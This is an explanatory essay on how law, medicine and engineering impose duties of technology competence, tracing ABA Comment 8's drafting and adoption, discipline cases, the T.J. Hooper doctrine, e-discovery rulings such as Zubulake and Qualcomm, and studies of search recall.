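# How Law, Medicine and Engineering Set Competence Duties for New Tools, and What the Record Means for AI

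## What is a duty of technology competence?

A duty of technology competence is a professional obligation to understand the tools a practitioner relies on, or at least to be able to use them properly. Lawyers, doctors and engineers all have such duties, which they took on as electronic documents, electronic patient records and design software replaced paper. AI systems that draft briefs, read scans and propose designs have now reopened the question of what a practitioner must know before trusting a machine's output. One duty may require only general alertness to new technology, while another makes a single engineer responsible for every line of a drawing that software produced. How much a duty matters depends partly on who wrote it, who can punish a breach, and whether it changes anyone's behavior.

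### How a licensed profession governs itself

In the United States, state governments license most professionals. A legislature passes a practice act, a statute that forbids unlicensed people to do the work and sets up a board to grant and withdraw licenses. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state engineering boards belong, publishes a template for such statutes, the *Model Law* (2023). Under the template, engineering practice is "a privilege granted by this jurisdiction", and the board is an independent agency funded by fees rather than the state's general fund.

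Medicine works in much the same way. A typical state medical board consists of volunteer doctors and members of the public, usually appointed by the governor, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*. The board licenses a person to practice medicine, without regard to specialty, so the license alone does not determine whether its holder can use a particular scanner or surgical robot. A hospital usually makes that decision.

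Ultimate authority over lawyers lies largely with the courts. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, provides a common template, the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. A commission that the ABA created in 1977 studied and drafted the rules over six years. They are not binding until a state adopts them, and states often change the wording when they do.

Self-government has an obvious weakness because the people who write the duties also have to live under them. The preamble to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Rules of Professional Responsibility* (1994) acknowledges this by requiring the profession to frame its regulations in the public interest and not for the "parochial or self-interested concerns of the bar". Lawyers who meet their obligations also remove the need for government to step in. A profession facing a new tool therefore has reason to write some duty,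 but also to keep it mild.

### Which texts bind

A statute ranks highest, and a board can make rules only within the powers the statute gives it. A conduct rule that a court or board has properly adopted ranks next. It binds every member, and breaking it is a ground for discipline. The Connecticut Bar Association's *Informal Ethics Opinions* page says the rules of conduct "have the force of law on attorneys".

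Each rule is followed by explanatory notes called comments. In the Missouri court's version, which follows the national template, comments "do not add obligations to the Rules" and only offer guidance on how to comply. Margaret Raymond argues in *No Comment* that the profession broadly misunderstands the comments' role, in part because their drafters mixed mandatory and advisory language and let the notes grow longer and harder to follow. This matters here because the best-known technology duty for American lawyers appears in a comment, Comment 8 to the Model Rules' competence rule. The binding obligation is the rule's general requirement of competence, which the comment helps disciplinary bodies interpret.

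An ethics opinion, a bar committee's answer to a question about conduct, is weaker still. In Connecticut, such opinions bind neither the courts nor the committee that hears grievances against lawyers. They can be influential, though. The State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions* page describes the bar's opinions as non-binding but notes that the California Supreme Court and the state's appeal courts frequently cite them.

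The standard of care comes from negligence law, which is separate from the rules of professional conduct. It is the level of care that a court expects of a reasonable practitioner when a client or patient sues, and judges and juries decide it case by case, usually after hearing expert witnesses. Missouri's court states that violating a conduct rule should not in itself give anyone grounds to sue, and that nothing in the rules should enlarge a lawyer's other legal duties. North Dakota Courts' *Scope* (2006) takes the same position but adds that a violation "may be evidence of breach of the applicable standard of conduct". The same lapse in using software could therefore help a plaintiff more in one state than in another.

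### Five forms a duty can take

Professions have written technology-competence duties in five main forms, which differ in what they require and in how easily an outsider can check whether a practitioner has complied.

| Form | What the practitioner must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness duty | Keep informed about technology in general, with no test and no named tool | A lawyer keeps abreast of relevant technology, as Comment 8 advises |
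| Training requirement | Complete set hours, cases or a test, sometimes before using a given tool | A surgeon performs a fixed number of supervised operations before using a new device alone |
| Sign-off duty | Answer for all the work that he or she signs or seals, whatever produced it | An engineer who seals a drawing answers for an error that the design software introduced |
| Verification duty | Check a specified output before relying on it | A lawyer looks up every case that a brief cites before filing it |
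| Use mandate | Use a named tool in named circumstances | A doctor consults the state's prescription database before prescribing an opioid |

A duty to stay aware of new technology is the hardest of these to enforce. Nobody can inspect what a lawyer has kept up with, and a breach tends to come to light only after something has gone wrong. A board can check a training certificate in minutes, but the certificate proves only that someone attended or passed a test, not that they will do the work skillfully. A verification duty is narrow, but a breach can be obvious, as when a cited case does not exist.

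Sign-off duties, by contrast, let practitioners choose their methods but settle in advance who is responsible for the result. They can also limit what a person may sign. NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024), from the North Carolina board that licenses engineers and surveyors, restates a binding rule that engineers may not seal plans unless they were in responsible charge, meaning they directly controlled and personally supervised the work. Such a rule doesn't mention software and needs no amendment when the software changes. It gives engineers a strong motive to understand their tools without explaining how to do so.

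### Who can enforce a duty

Licensing boards are the most visible enforcers. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* describes sanctions ranging from an order to take a course, through fines, reprimands and probation, to loss of the license. Its examples of unprofessional conduct include failing to meet the accepted standard of care and failing to complete required continuing education. Boards mostly open cases in response to complaints from patients, hospitals or other agencies. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,938 cases opened that year, a record, in a state with 65,005 licensees. The largest group, 1,545 cases, concerned substandard care other than prescribing. None of the three largest categories concerned technology as such, and a case about a doctor misusing an electronic record would most likely be counted as poor care.

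Courts can also impose sanctions in the case before them. A judge who finds that a lawyer has lost electronic evidence or cited a nonexistent case can fine the lawyer or penalize the client without waiting for a licensing body. Sanctions are quick and public, but they reach only people who appear in court, who are far more often lawyers than doctors or engineers.

Members of all the professions can be sued for negligence, but only once someone has suffered harm and thinks the loss worth suing over. The FSMB cautions that malpractice claims are not always a reliable measure of competence, since a doctor's specialty, location and mix of patients all affect the number of claims, and an insurer may settle without consulting the doctor or establishing fault. Some boards still investigate a doctor after a certain number of settlements.

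Hospitals enforce this duty through privileges, the permission a hospital gives a named doctor to perform a named procedure there. Because a medical license is general, a training requirement for one device fits naturally in privileges. A hospital can also act before a patient is harmed, by keeping a surgeon out of the operating room until he or she has done the required supervised cases, whereas a medical board would ordinarily learn of the problem from a complaint.

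Finally, insurers and public payers use money to influence practice. A government health program can pay more to clinics that use certain software and less to those that don't, and a liability insurer can set conditions on coverage. Payers don't need a finding of misconduct to act, and they can change how a whole profession works at once, but they reward whatever they can count on a claim form.

Together, these enforcers deal with only a small share of daily work. The Missouri court writes that compliance depends first on understanding and voluntary compliance, then on the opinion of peers and the public, and only "when necessary" on disciplinary proceedings. This fairly describes how most professional rules work, so the number of punishments is weak evidence of whether a rule has changed ordinary practice.

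### Using a tool well and having to use it

Most technology-competence duties apply to people who have already chosen a tool. A lawyer who never uses search software cannot misuse it, so for a long time abstaining was a safe way to comply. A duty to adopt a tool removes that option. Legislatures and payers can create such a duty openly by mandating use, but a court can also create one after the fact by deciding that a reasonable practitioner would have had the device.

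The classic authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's opinion about two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 each was towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast toward New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau's station at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater after the morning report, which was milder than the evening warning of winds "becoming fresh to strong". The tugs' masters missed the evening warning because their radio sets were not working. The masters owned the sets, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised them.

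Only one line supplied radios, but Hand did not think this excused the tugs' owner. He wrote that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but that custom is never strictly the measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. "Courts must in the end say what is required." The appeal court upheld the finding that the tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked working radios. The barges were also unseaworthy, since they leaked and their pumps failed, so the trial judge had charged each tug with only half the damages for the barge it lost.

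The opinion is narrower than its most famous sentences suggest. Hand stressed that an adequate radio set was cheap, reasonably reliable if kept up, and the only way for a tug with a long, unwieldy tow to learn of some dangers. He also found no settled custom to override. Some tugs had sets and some did not, so the court could say that those who thought them necessary were right. The case is also as much about upkeep as purchase, since the tugs had radios on board but the owner had no arrangement for making sure they worked.

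Later courts extended the reasoning from seaworthiness to negligence, and occasionally to the professions. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under forty a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession's own standard did not require it. An Illinois appeal court wrote in 1995 that a professional's adherence to custom is "indicative of due care" but does not settle the matter. But *Helling* is unusual. In malpractice cases, American courts have generally deferred to what competent doctors customarily do, so a doctor who declines a new tool that most colleagues also decline faces a modest legal risk, which grows as more colleagues adopt the tool.

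### Testing whether a rule worked

A written duty of technology competence can fail at several points. Practitioners may never hear of it, may hear of it and carry on as before, or may change what they do without benefiting clients, patients or the public, as when a doctor clicks through a required screen without reading it. A duty works if it makes practitioners more aware, changes their conduct and thereby improves results, compared with what would have happened without it.

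A survey of doctors illustrates how many people can drop out between those steps, even when nearly all of them know of a recommendation. For *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996), Pathman and colleagues mailed questionnaires to 3,014 family doctors and pediatricians in nine states about two national vaccine recommendations, and about two-thirds replied. For the recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, 98.4% of respondents knew of it, 70.4% agreed with it and 77.7% had adopted it, but only 30.1% regularly followed it. For a newer whooping cough vaccine, the figures fell from 89.8% awareness to 35.2% adherence. About one doctor in nine had adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it, so doctors don't always need to be persuaded before they adopt a practice. These were recommendations, not binding duties,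 and the doctors reported their own behavior, which if anything would make the adherence figures too high.

A survey of this kind also cannot show what the doctors would have done without the recommendation. Some would have given the vaccine anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison has the same problem, because tools improve, younger practitioners arrive and habits change whether or not a rule exists.

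The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same period in a similar group that is not. If the error rate falls from 10% to 6% in a state that adopts a rule, and from 10% to 8% in a neighboring state that does not, the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points. The estimate is sound only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

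*Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) sets out further conditions for the method, and professional rules may not meet several of them. The method assumes that nobody acts on a rule early, but boards and bar associations debate their rules in public for months or years. It also assumes that a rule affects only the group that adopts it. A lawyer in a state that has not adopted a model rule may read the same journals and take the same courses as one in a state that has, which would make the rule look weaker than it is. States also adopt rules at different dates, and the standard statistical model can use early adopters as the comparison group for late ones. When a rule's effect varies between places or over time, the model can in extreme cases estimate a benefit where every adopter saw harm,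 or the reverse. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each wave of adopters only with places that have not yet adopted the rule or never do.

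## How did lawyers acquire a written duty to understand technology?

American lawyers acquired a written duty to understand technology in August 2012, when the ABA added nine words to the notes on its competence rule. Model Rule 1.1 already required the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation "reasonably necessary" for a client's matter, and a note beneath it already advised lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and its practice. The amended note, Comment 8, adds "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

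### Three versions of one sentence

Carolyn Lamm, then the ABA's president, created the Commission on Ethics 20/20 in 2009 to review the Model Rules in light of technology and globalization. The commission mostly clarified existing rules, and its chief reporter, the law professor Andrew Perlman, called the proposals "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Some observers had hoped for a revolution in the rules and others had feared one, according to the ABA Journal's *Come the Evolution* (2012).

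Rosenof (2022), in *The Fate of Comment 8*, a student comment in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, traces the wording. The commission's May 2011 draft of the note did not mention technology. Like the existing note, it advised lawyers to keep abreast of the law and its practice, continue studying and meet their continuing-education requirements. The revised draft of September 19, 2011 added "including the benefits and risks associated with technology". The change attracted little notice at first. Simon (2011), in *Last Chance to Comment on ABA Ethics 20/20 Draft Proposals*, set out to chart every proposed amendment for New York lawyers before comments closed on November 30, but the chart omits this one.

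The word "relevant" was probably added in the last weeks before the ABA voted on the amendment. Rosenof writes that the ABA adopted the September text verbatim, but the two versions she quotes differ by that word. *ABA to Tackle Technology Issues in Model Rules at August Meeting* (Barkett, 2012) still quoted the proposal without it on June 25, 2012. The ABA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, approved the text six weeks later, on August 6. A blog report from that day, *ABA approves changes to the Model Rules* (2012), mentions that the resolution containing the amendment "underwent minor changes" after the ABA posted it. "Relevant" is the only limit in the phrase, and most of the later argument is about what it means.

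The note changed from Comment 6 to Comment 8 because the commission added two comments about outsourcing before it. Several states that adopted the technology phrase without the renumbering still call it Comment 6.

### What the commission said the words were for

The commission had ordinary office technology in mind. Rosenof reports that lawyers were giving more of their advice through electronic media and that client confidences had moved from filing cabinets to laptops, phones, tablets and the cloud. In its explanation of the draft, reproduced in Dooling (2014), *Technology & The Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, the commission gave the example that a lawyer would have difficulty serving clients competently without knowing how to use email or create an electronic document. The commission also wrote that the amendment "does not impose any new obligations on lawyers", because the duty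 to follow changes in practice already covered technology, and that the added words would clarify and emphasize this.

Its co-chair Jamie Gorelick had a more specific worry. She told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013) that many older lawyers might not realize that a document they send can contain client confidences in its metadata, the hidden record of authors, edits and comments that word processors keep. This is the strongest argument for an awareness duty, because a lawyer who does not know that metadata exists cannot decide to remove it.

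The same resolution added a stronger provision, Model Rule 1.6(c), which requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to client information. Maute (2014), in *Facing 21st Century Realities*, thought it arguably the most important of the 2012 amendments. It is in the text of the rule, which is binding, while the provision on keeping up with technology appears only in a comment. A lawyer who loses a client's files to a hacker may therefore have broken a binding rule.

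Some lawyers objected before the vote. According to Rosenof, they complained that the phrase might ask more of lawyers than they can or should have to deliver, and that it was unnecessary because the commission gave no guidance on how much a lawyer needed to know. The commission had arguably conceded that the phrase was unnecessary by denying that it changed anything. A committee of the District of Columbia Bar later objected that it made little sense to single out one skill from all those that a competent lawyer needs.

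### Adoption by the states

Delaware was the first state to adopt a duty of technology competence, effective March 1, 2013. According to the dates in LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, 21 states had adopted some version by the end of 2015 and 38 by the end of 2019. California and Hawaii followed in 2021. The District of Columbia, which had resisted the duty, adopted it in April 2025, and Puerto Rico's version took effect in January 2026. As of May 2026, 40 states, the District and Puerto Rico had adopted the duty.

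The ten remaining states are Alabama, Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island and South Dakota. Maute had predicted that Mississippi would have little difficulty accepting the change. Lawyers in these states still have a general duty of competence, and if the commission was right that this duty already covered technology, they have the same obligation as lawyers elsewhere.

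Most adopting states copied the ABA's sentence word for word. The others mainly tried to define "relevant", as the variants collected by Rosenof and in LexisNexis' *Litigation Technology Competence State Law Survey* (2023) show. Two further models come from Canada and from England and Wales.

| Jurisdiction | Date | How the text differs from Comment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 2014 | Covers technology relevant to the lawyer's own practice |
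| West Virginia | 2015 | Uses "must" in place of "should" |
| New York | 2015 | Covers technology the lawyer uses to serve clients or to store or send confidential information |
| Louisiana | 2018 | Puts a promise to stay informed in a code of professionalism, outside the conduct rules |
| Canada (national model) | 2019 | Adds an ability to use relevant technology, subject to what is reasonably available |
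| Michigan | 2020 | Covers technology reasonably necessary to represent the client in a particular matter |
| England and Wales (solicitors) | 2019 | Requires up-to-date knowledge and skills, with no mention of technology |

New York's version is the narrowest of these in one respect, because it covers only tools that a lawyer already uses, while the ABA's text can also cover relevant tools that the lawyer has never used. New Hampshire kept the ABA's sentence but added a committee note that the requirement could assume more time and resources than many lawyers have. Realistically, according to the note, a lawyer should keep reasonably abreast of the "readily determinable" benefits and risks of the technology that the lawyer and similar lawyers use.

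The Federation of Law Societies of Canada added commentary on technology to its Model Code in October 2019. The Code binds lawyers only where a provincial or territorial law society adopts it. The commentary goes further than Comment 8, saying that a lawyer should develop both an understanding of relevant technology and an ability to use it. The expected level depends on whether the lawyer's practice needs the technology and whether it is reasonably available, considering the type of practice, its location and what clients require. A rural lawyer with a poor internet connection could rely on that qualification, whereas Comment 8 does not address access.

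Solicitors in England and Wales have no equivalent clause. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, in force since November 2019, binds them directly and requires them to maintain their competence and keep their professional knowledge and skills up to date. This is close in substance to Georgia's comment, which only recommends continuing study and education.

### Three discipline cases

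If Comment 8 had changed what regulators punish, the change should appear in discipline cases where technology was the problem. Three such cases come up often, and the comment was in force for only one of them.

In *In re Harris* (2008), a lawyer tried to file a client's bankruptcy case on paper after the federal bankruptcy court had begun to require electronic filing. The Supreme Court of Kansas held that he had not represented the client competently and suspended him for three months. He regained his license in 2010. The change in technology was the immediate cause, but he broke a filing requirement, and a lawyer who ignored a rule about page limits or fees would have been in similar trouble. Kansas adopted the comment six years after the decision.

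*State ex rel. Oklahoma Bar Association v. Oliver* (2016) also began in a bankruptcy court, which suspended James Oliver after he repeatedly failed to file documents electronically in the proper form. Oliver did not report the suspension to the state bar, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court publicly censured him. The case arose from his difficulty with the filing system rather than ignorance of bankruptcy law, so it is the clearest example of the three of a lawyer getting into trouble through poor computer skills. His failure to report the suspension, however, was an ordinary breach. The court ruled in the spring of 2016, before Oklahoma adopted the comment on September 19 of that year.

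Ohio had adopted the comment by 2021, when its Supreme Court cited it in *Disciplinary Counsel v. Valenti*. According to LexisNexis, the court found that the lawyer was not "sufficiently technologically competent" when she filed a draft of a brief and failed to save the final version. Rosenof also lists pleadings filed late and a deposition scheduled for the same day as a hearing, with no notice of the conflict to the court or the client. The disciplinary board recommended a six-month suspension, which the lawyer would avoid by meeting conditions that included six hours of courses on law-office management. Rosenof objects that a lawyer can mismanage a paper calendar just as easily, which is true of the deadlines but less so of the lost brief. The comment covered part of the misconduct, but the missed deadlines would have supported discipline in any state.

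Courts also expected lawyers to have some skill with technology before their states adopted the comment. Perlman describes an Iowa case from 2013 in which a client received an email from Nigeria promising an inheritance of nearly $19 million once he paid $177,660 in taxes. His lawyer raised the money from other clients, who lost it. Iowa's highest court disciplined the lawyer and criticized him for not making a "cursory internet search", two years before the state adopted the comment. In 2010, the Supreme Court of Missouri held that lawyers must make reasonable efforts to look up jurors' past lawsuits in the state's online records before trial, seven years before Missouri adopted the comment in 2017.

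The comment's influence is easier to see in judges' reasoning than in punishments. In 2014 a Delaware court quoted it when refusing to accept a lawyer's professed ignorance of technology as an excuse for discovery misconduct (failures in handing over evidence). California's State Bar quoted it in a 2015 ethics opinion on electronic evidence, six years before the state adopted it. In both instances, the general duty of competence could probably have supported the same conclusion without the comment.

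### Is the standard too vague?

Rosenof argues that the nine-word phrase should be deleted. She writes that lawyers cannot comply with a duty if they don't know what it contains, and that Comment 8 offers "no boundaries or roadmap". A court could decide that relevant technology includes software for modeling litigation outcomes or AI for choosing jurors, and then discipline a lawyer who had never had reason to use either. She considers the narrower wording of New York and North Carolina an improvement but still too broad, since the technology it covers will keep changing. Instead, she would require courses on technology and have each state consider creating a body like Delaware's Commission on Law and Technology, which the state's supreme court created in 2013 to publish guidance for lawyers.

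She adds that other professions manage without such a clause. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires competence but does not mention technology, and the American Medical Association's ethics opinions address it only for doctors who practice remotely or use social media. The comparison with engineers is weaker than it looks, because their sign-off duty reduces the need for a separate duty to keep informed.

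In *The Twenty-First Century Lawyer's Evolving Ethical Duty of Competence* (2014), Perlman agrees that the wording is vague and says the commission "intended for it to be so". He writes that twenty years earlier nobody expected lawyers to defend against cyberattacks or search electronic evidence, and that the skills of later decades were just as hard to foresee. His list for 2014 includes strong passwords, encryption, removing metadata and spotting fraudulent emails. Had the ABA written that list into the rule, it would need rewriting by now and would not apply to AI. Because the rule requires only what is reasonably necessary to represent the client, Perlman told a panel that "the bottom line is reasonableness", according to the ABA Journal's *The Fundamentals* (2014).

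The evidence so far favors Perlman on the danger of unfair punishment. None of the cases Rosenof collects involves a lawyer disciplined for neglecting a tool they had no reason to use. She also concludes that the ABA meant the technology duty to be advisory, because the rule says "shall" while the comment says "should". Maute expected regulators to be cautious too, but thought the comment could matter more in lawsuits over high-stakes work, where a court might use it to help define what a lawyer owes a client. Such lawsuits seem a more realistic risk for lawyers than unfair discipline.

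Rosenof's complaint about guidance is harder to answer. A lawyer in Kansas or Oklahoma would not have learned from Comment 8 that the bankruptcy court had stopped taking paper. That information was in the court's filing requirements, which also gave a clear test of whether the lawyer had complied. The vague text lasts because it leaves the detail to other documents, so its usefulness depends on whether courts and bar committees write them. New Hampshire and Delaware adopted the ABA's sentence unchanged, but both saw a need to supplement it.

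No study has isolated the comment's effect on lawyers' conduct. The spillover between states noted earlier would weaken a difference-in-differences comparison, as would the duty of competence that lawyers in every state already had. Discipline records also don't measure technological skill, because regulators file cases involving poor skill under neglect, lateness or incompetence. Perlman does mention one direct test by a client. Casey Flaherty, a lawyer at the carmaker Kia's American subsidiary, audited how well the company's outside law firms used everyday software such as word processors and spreadsheets. Work that should have taken an hour took them five on average. Perlman had an interest in the audit because he was helping Flaherty automate it for wider use, and it covered only firms that worked for Kia. But it measured a kind of incompetence that costs clients money and almost never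 reaches a disciplinary board.

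## What did e-discovery require of lawyers, and did enforcement change their conduct?

E-discovery means finding, preserving and handing over electronic documents as evidence in a lawsuit. American courts spelled out what lawyers must know about it, in far more detail than Comment 8 does.

In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial. Each side searches its own files, and the opponent sees only what that search turns up. A bad search can easily go unnoticed, because the opponent has no list of what the search should have found.

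### Where a lawyer can go wrong

| Step | What the lawyer must see to | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Find out who holds relevant material and on which systems | The lawyer never learns that an employee keeps a separate archive |
| Preserve | Stop routine deletion once a lawsuit is likely | The client's technicians go on recycling backup tapes |
| Collect | Copy the material without altering it | Nobody asks a key employee for her files |
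| Search | Choose terms or software that pick out the relevant documents | Untested keywords miss most of them |
| Review | Check the results for relevance and for privilege, the protection of lawyer-client communications | The lawyer hands over privileged emails |
| Produce | Deliver the documents on time and in a usable format | The files arrive late, or in a form the other side cannot search |

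Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to repair. A lawyer can rerun a poor search, but not on an erased tape. Much of the work also depends on the client's staff, so a large part of the skill is knowing what to ask them.

### From *Zubulake* to the federal rules

Laura Zubulake filed a sex discrimination charge against her employer, the bank UBS, in August 2001 and later sued. Some of the emails she wanted survived only on backup tapes. Judge Shira Scheindlin, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, wrote five opinions in the case, and the last two became the foundation of e-discovery law.

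In October 2003, in the fourth opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Scheindlin held that a party that reasonably anticipates a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of documents and issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep whatever may be relevant. UBS had lost tapes it should have kept. Zubulake wanted an adverse inference instruction, which tells jurors they may assume lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Scheindlin refused because nothing showed that the lost material would have favored Zubulake, but she made UBS pay for several witnesses to be questioned again.

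That questioning exposed more deleted emails, and others that had been in employees' active files for almost two years. In her fifth opinion, for the Southern District of New York (2004), Scheindlin wrote that counsel must become "fully familiar" with the client's retention policies and with how it stores data. They should speak directly to the key people in the dispute, collect copies of those people's active files and make sure the relevant backup tapes are set aside. Sending every employee a notice and expecting compliance is not enough.

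UBS's lawyers had come close to meeting this standard. They told employees to keep relevant material in August 2001 and repeated the instruction several times. But they never sent it to a senior human resources employee who was closely involved in Zubulake's dismissal, and they never asked another employee for her files. A third told them that she kept an "archive", by which she meant a separate active file on her computer. They did not ask her what she meant, though doing so would have taken no technical training.

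Scheindlin put most of the blame on UBS, whose staff had deleted emails against clear instructions. This time she granted the adverse inference instruction and made the bank pay the costs of the motion. She did not penalize the lawyers, because she thought they had acted reasonably by the standards of the time in directing the client to preserve documents. But she called for lawyers to repeat a hold regularly and monitor compliance, which a commentary published soon afterward, Mondaq's *What we have here is a failure to communicate…*, judged was probably not yet common practice. Like Learned Hand in the tugboat radio case, she set the requirement above the custom of the trade. Her opinion did not bind other courts, but judges in New York were still quoting it in 2026.

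The federal courts amended six of their procedural rules in December 2006 to cover electronically stored information. Opposing lawyers had to discuss it at the start of a case, and a party could object to searching sources that were too costly to reach. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the journal *Judicature*, reprints a safe harbor from the amendments. Except in unusual circumstances, it barred judges from using the rules to sanction a party for information lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. An older provision, Rule 26(g), already required a lawyer to sign discovery responses after a reasonable inquiry, but the rules did not explain how to search a client's files competently.

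### The six Qualcomm lawyers

The most famous attempt to punish lawyers for an e-discovery failure arose from the chipmaker Qualcomm's suit against its rival Broadcom over two patents. At the end of the trial, a Qualcomm witness mentioned emails that the company had never produced. There were thousands of them, and they contradicted one of Qualcomm's main arguments. At a later hearing, Magistrate Judge Barbara Major told the company's lawyers, "If there isn't some kind of sanction, there's no deterrence," according to the ABA Journal's *Sanctions Will Deter Discovery Abuse, Qualcomm Magistrate Says*.

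Major's January 2008 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* made Qualcomm pay about $8.5 million. She also found that six of its outside lawyers had helped it withhold the emails by failing to check properly whether its search was adequate. She did not fine the six, but she referred them to the State Bar of California for investigation and ordered them to attend an ethics program.

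The sanctions on the lawyers lasted two months. Qualcomm had not waived the confidentiality of its communications with them, which had limited their ability to explain themselves. In March 2008 the trial judge, Rudi Brewster, sent that part of the case back in an *Order Remanding in Part Order of Magistrate Court re Motion for Sanctions* so that the lawyers could defend themselves. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2010), the inquiry that followed produced well over 100,000 pages of documents. In April 2010 Major issued an *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys*. She still found a "massive discovery failure", but she blamed mistakes and poor communication on both sides and found that the lawyers had made significant efforts to comply. According to Courthouse News, she also criticized an "incredible lack of candor" among the main Qualcomm employees. The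 company did not appeal its own penalty.

*Fatal Discovery* (Rosenbloom, 2010) suggests that a better understanding of Qualcomm's computer systems would have helped the lawyers. Their lack of understanding was a competence problem, and it went unpunished. The title of a law blog's report, *Court Declines to Impose Sanctions Against Qualcomm Attorneys Absent Evidence of Bad Faith*, indicates that the outcome depended on the lawyers' honesty. A lawyer who honestly fails to ask the right question about a client's servers can do as much damage as one who hides the answer, but would not face this kind of sanction.

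### Incompetence as an excuse

In *James v. National Financial LLC*, the 2014 Delaware case that quoted Comment 8, a lawyer offered technological ignorance as a defense. Gloria James had borrowed $200 from a payday lender at an annual rate of 838.45%, and sued it on behalf of herself and other borrowers. The court ordered the lender to produce data on its loans, including their interest rates. The lender's owner exported the data himself, left several columns blank and supplied rates that did not match the loan documents. Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery then ordered the lender to hire a qualified consultant who would extract the data and give a sworn account of how it was done.

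The owner met a consultant for about an hour, at a cost of $60, and never mentioned the order. They spent about twenty minutes discussing a different matter, how to get the company's paper records typed into a computer. The company's lawyer sent the other side the consultant's letter about typing up the records. When they objected, he sent a copy that one of the company's managers had notarized without the consultant's knowledge. At the hearing the lawyer told Laster, "I am not computer literate", and said he needed a secretary's help to turn on the computer.

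Laster replied in his opinion, "Professed technological incompetence is not an excuse for discovery misconduct." He treated it as proven that the disclosed interest rates were wrong, and ordered the lender and its lawyer to pay the expenses their failure had caused. A footnote explained that he cited the comment only to show how inadequate the excuse was, and had made no finding of an ethics violation. Laster also concluded that the lender and its lawyer willfully disregarded their obligations and tried to mislead James. The decision rejects technological incompetence as an excuse for misconduct, but it does not show a court punishing a lawyer who was merely bad with computers.

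### California's nine tasks

The fullest description of the required skills is the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion No. 2015-193* (2015). The bar's ethics committee wrote that a lawyer handling e-discovery should be able to do nine things, alone or with expert help:

1. Assess at the outset what e-discovery the case needs and what issues it raises.
2. Put procedures in place to preserve electronic documents.
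3. Analyze and understand the client's systems and storage.
4. Advise the client on the options for collecting and preserving data.
5. Identify the people who hold potentially relevant material.
6. Confer competently with the opposing lawyer about an e-discovery plan.
7. Perform data searches.
8. Collect the material in a way that preserves its integrity.
9. Produce what is relevant and not privileged in a recognized and appropriate manner.

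A few years earlier, only e-discovery specialists had known how to do these tasks, according to e-Discovery Team's *The Nine Tasks the California Bar Says an Attorney Must Know* (2017). The committee did not expect every lawyer to become a specialist. A lawyer without the skills can acquire them before the work is due, bring in a technical consultant or a competent colleague, or decline the case. The expert can be an outside vendor, a junior lawyer or even someone who works for the client. The lawyer cannot delegate the duty to supervise, and must stay involved, explain the legal issues to everyone working on the data, and test the results before releasing anything.

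The committee used an invented case to show how easily this can go wrong. A lawyer agrees to let the opponent's chosen vendor search his client's network using keywords both sides have approved. He does not test the keywords first. He assumes that the client's technicians understand searches, and he trusts the chief executive, who assured him that the lawyer's paper copies were complete. He feels safe because the agreement lets him take back any privileged documents he hands over by accident. The search gives a competitor details of the client's unreleased product, which the agreement does not cover, and also reveals that the client's normal deletion schedule has been erasing evidence. Consulting an expert at the start could have helped prevent much of this.

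The opinion is advisory. Under the California rule then in force, a lawyer faced discipline only for an intentional, reckless or repeated failure to act competently, and the committee did not decide whether its hypothetical lawyer's conduct met that test. It also said it did not intend to set the standard of care for negligence suits. The nine tasks are therefore a useful guide to what lawyers should learn, but the opinion does little to enforce them.

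### How a lawyer can miss most of the documents

Search, the seventh task, is unusual because a lawyer can do it badly and still be sure it went well. David Blair and M. E. Maron showed this in a 1985 study of a real lawsuit with about 40,000 documents in a searchable database. The two lawyers defending the case described what they needed in 51 requests, and trained paralegals ran and revised the searches until the lawyers were satisfied. The lawyers had insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they believed the searches had found that many.

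Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and asked the lawyers to judge those too. Average recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, was about 20%. About 79% of the documents that the searches did return were relevant, which helps to explain the lawyers' confidence, because they could not see what the searches had missed.

The searches missed documents mainly because people used different words for the same event. Searches for "accident" missed documents that called it an incident, a problem or a difficulty, and people who might have been to blame were especially likely to choose a gentle phrase such as "unfortunate situation". The study covered one case and one early search system, so its 20% figure does not describe searches today. But lawyers can still overestimate how much a search has found, because the proportion of relevant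 documents among the results does not show how many relevant documents are missing.

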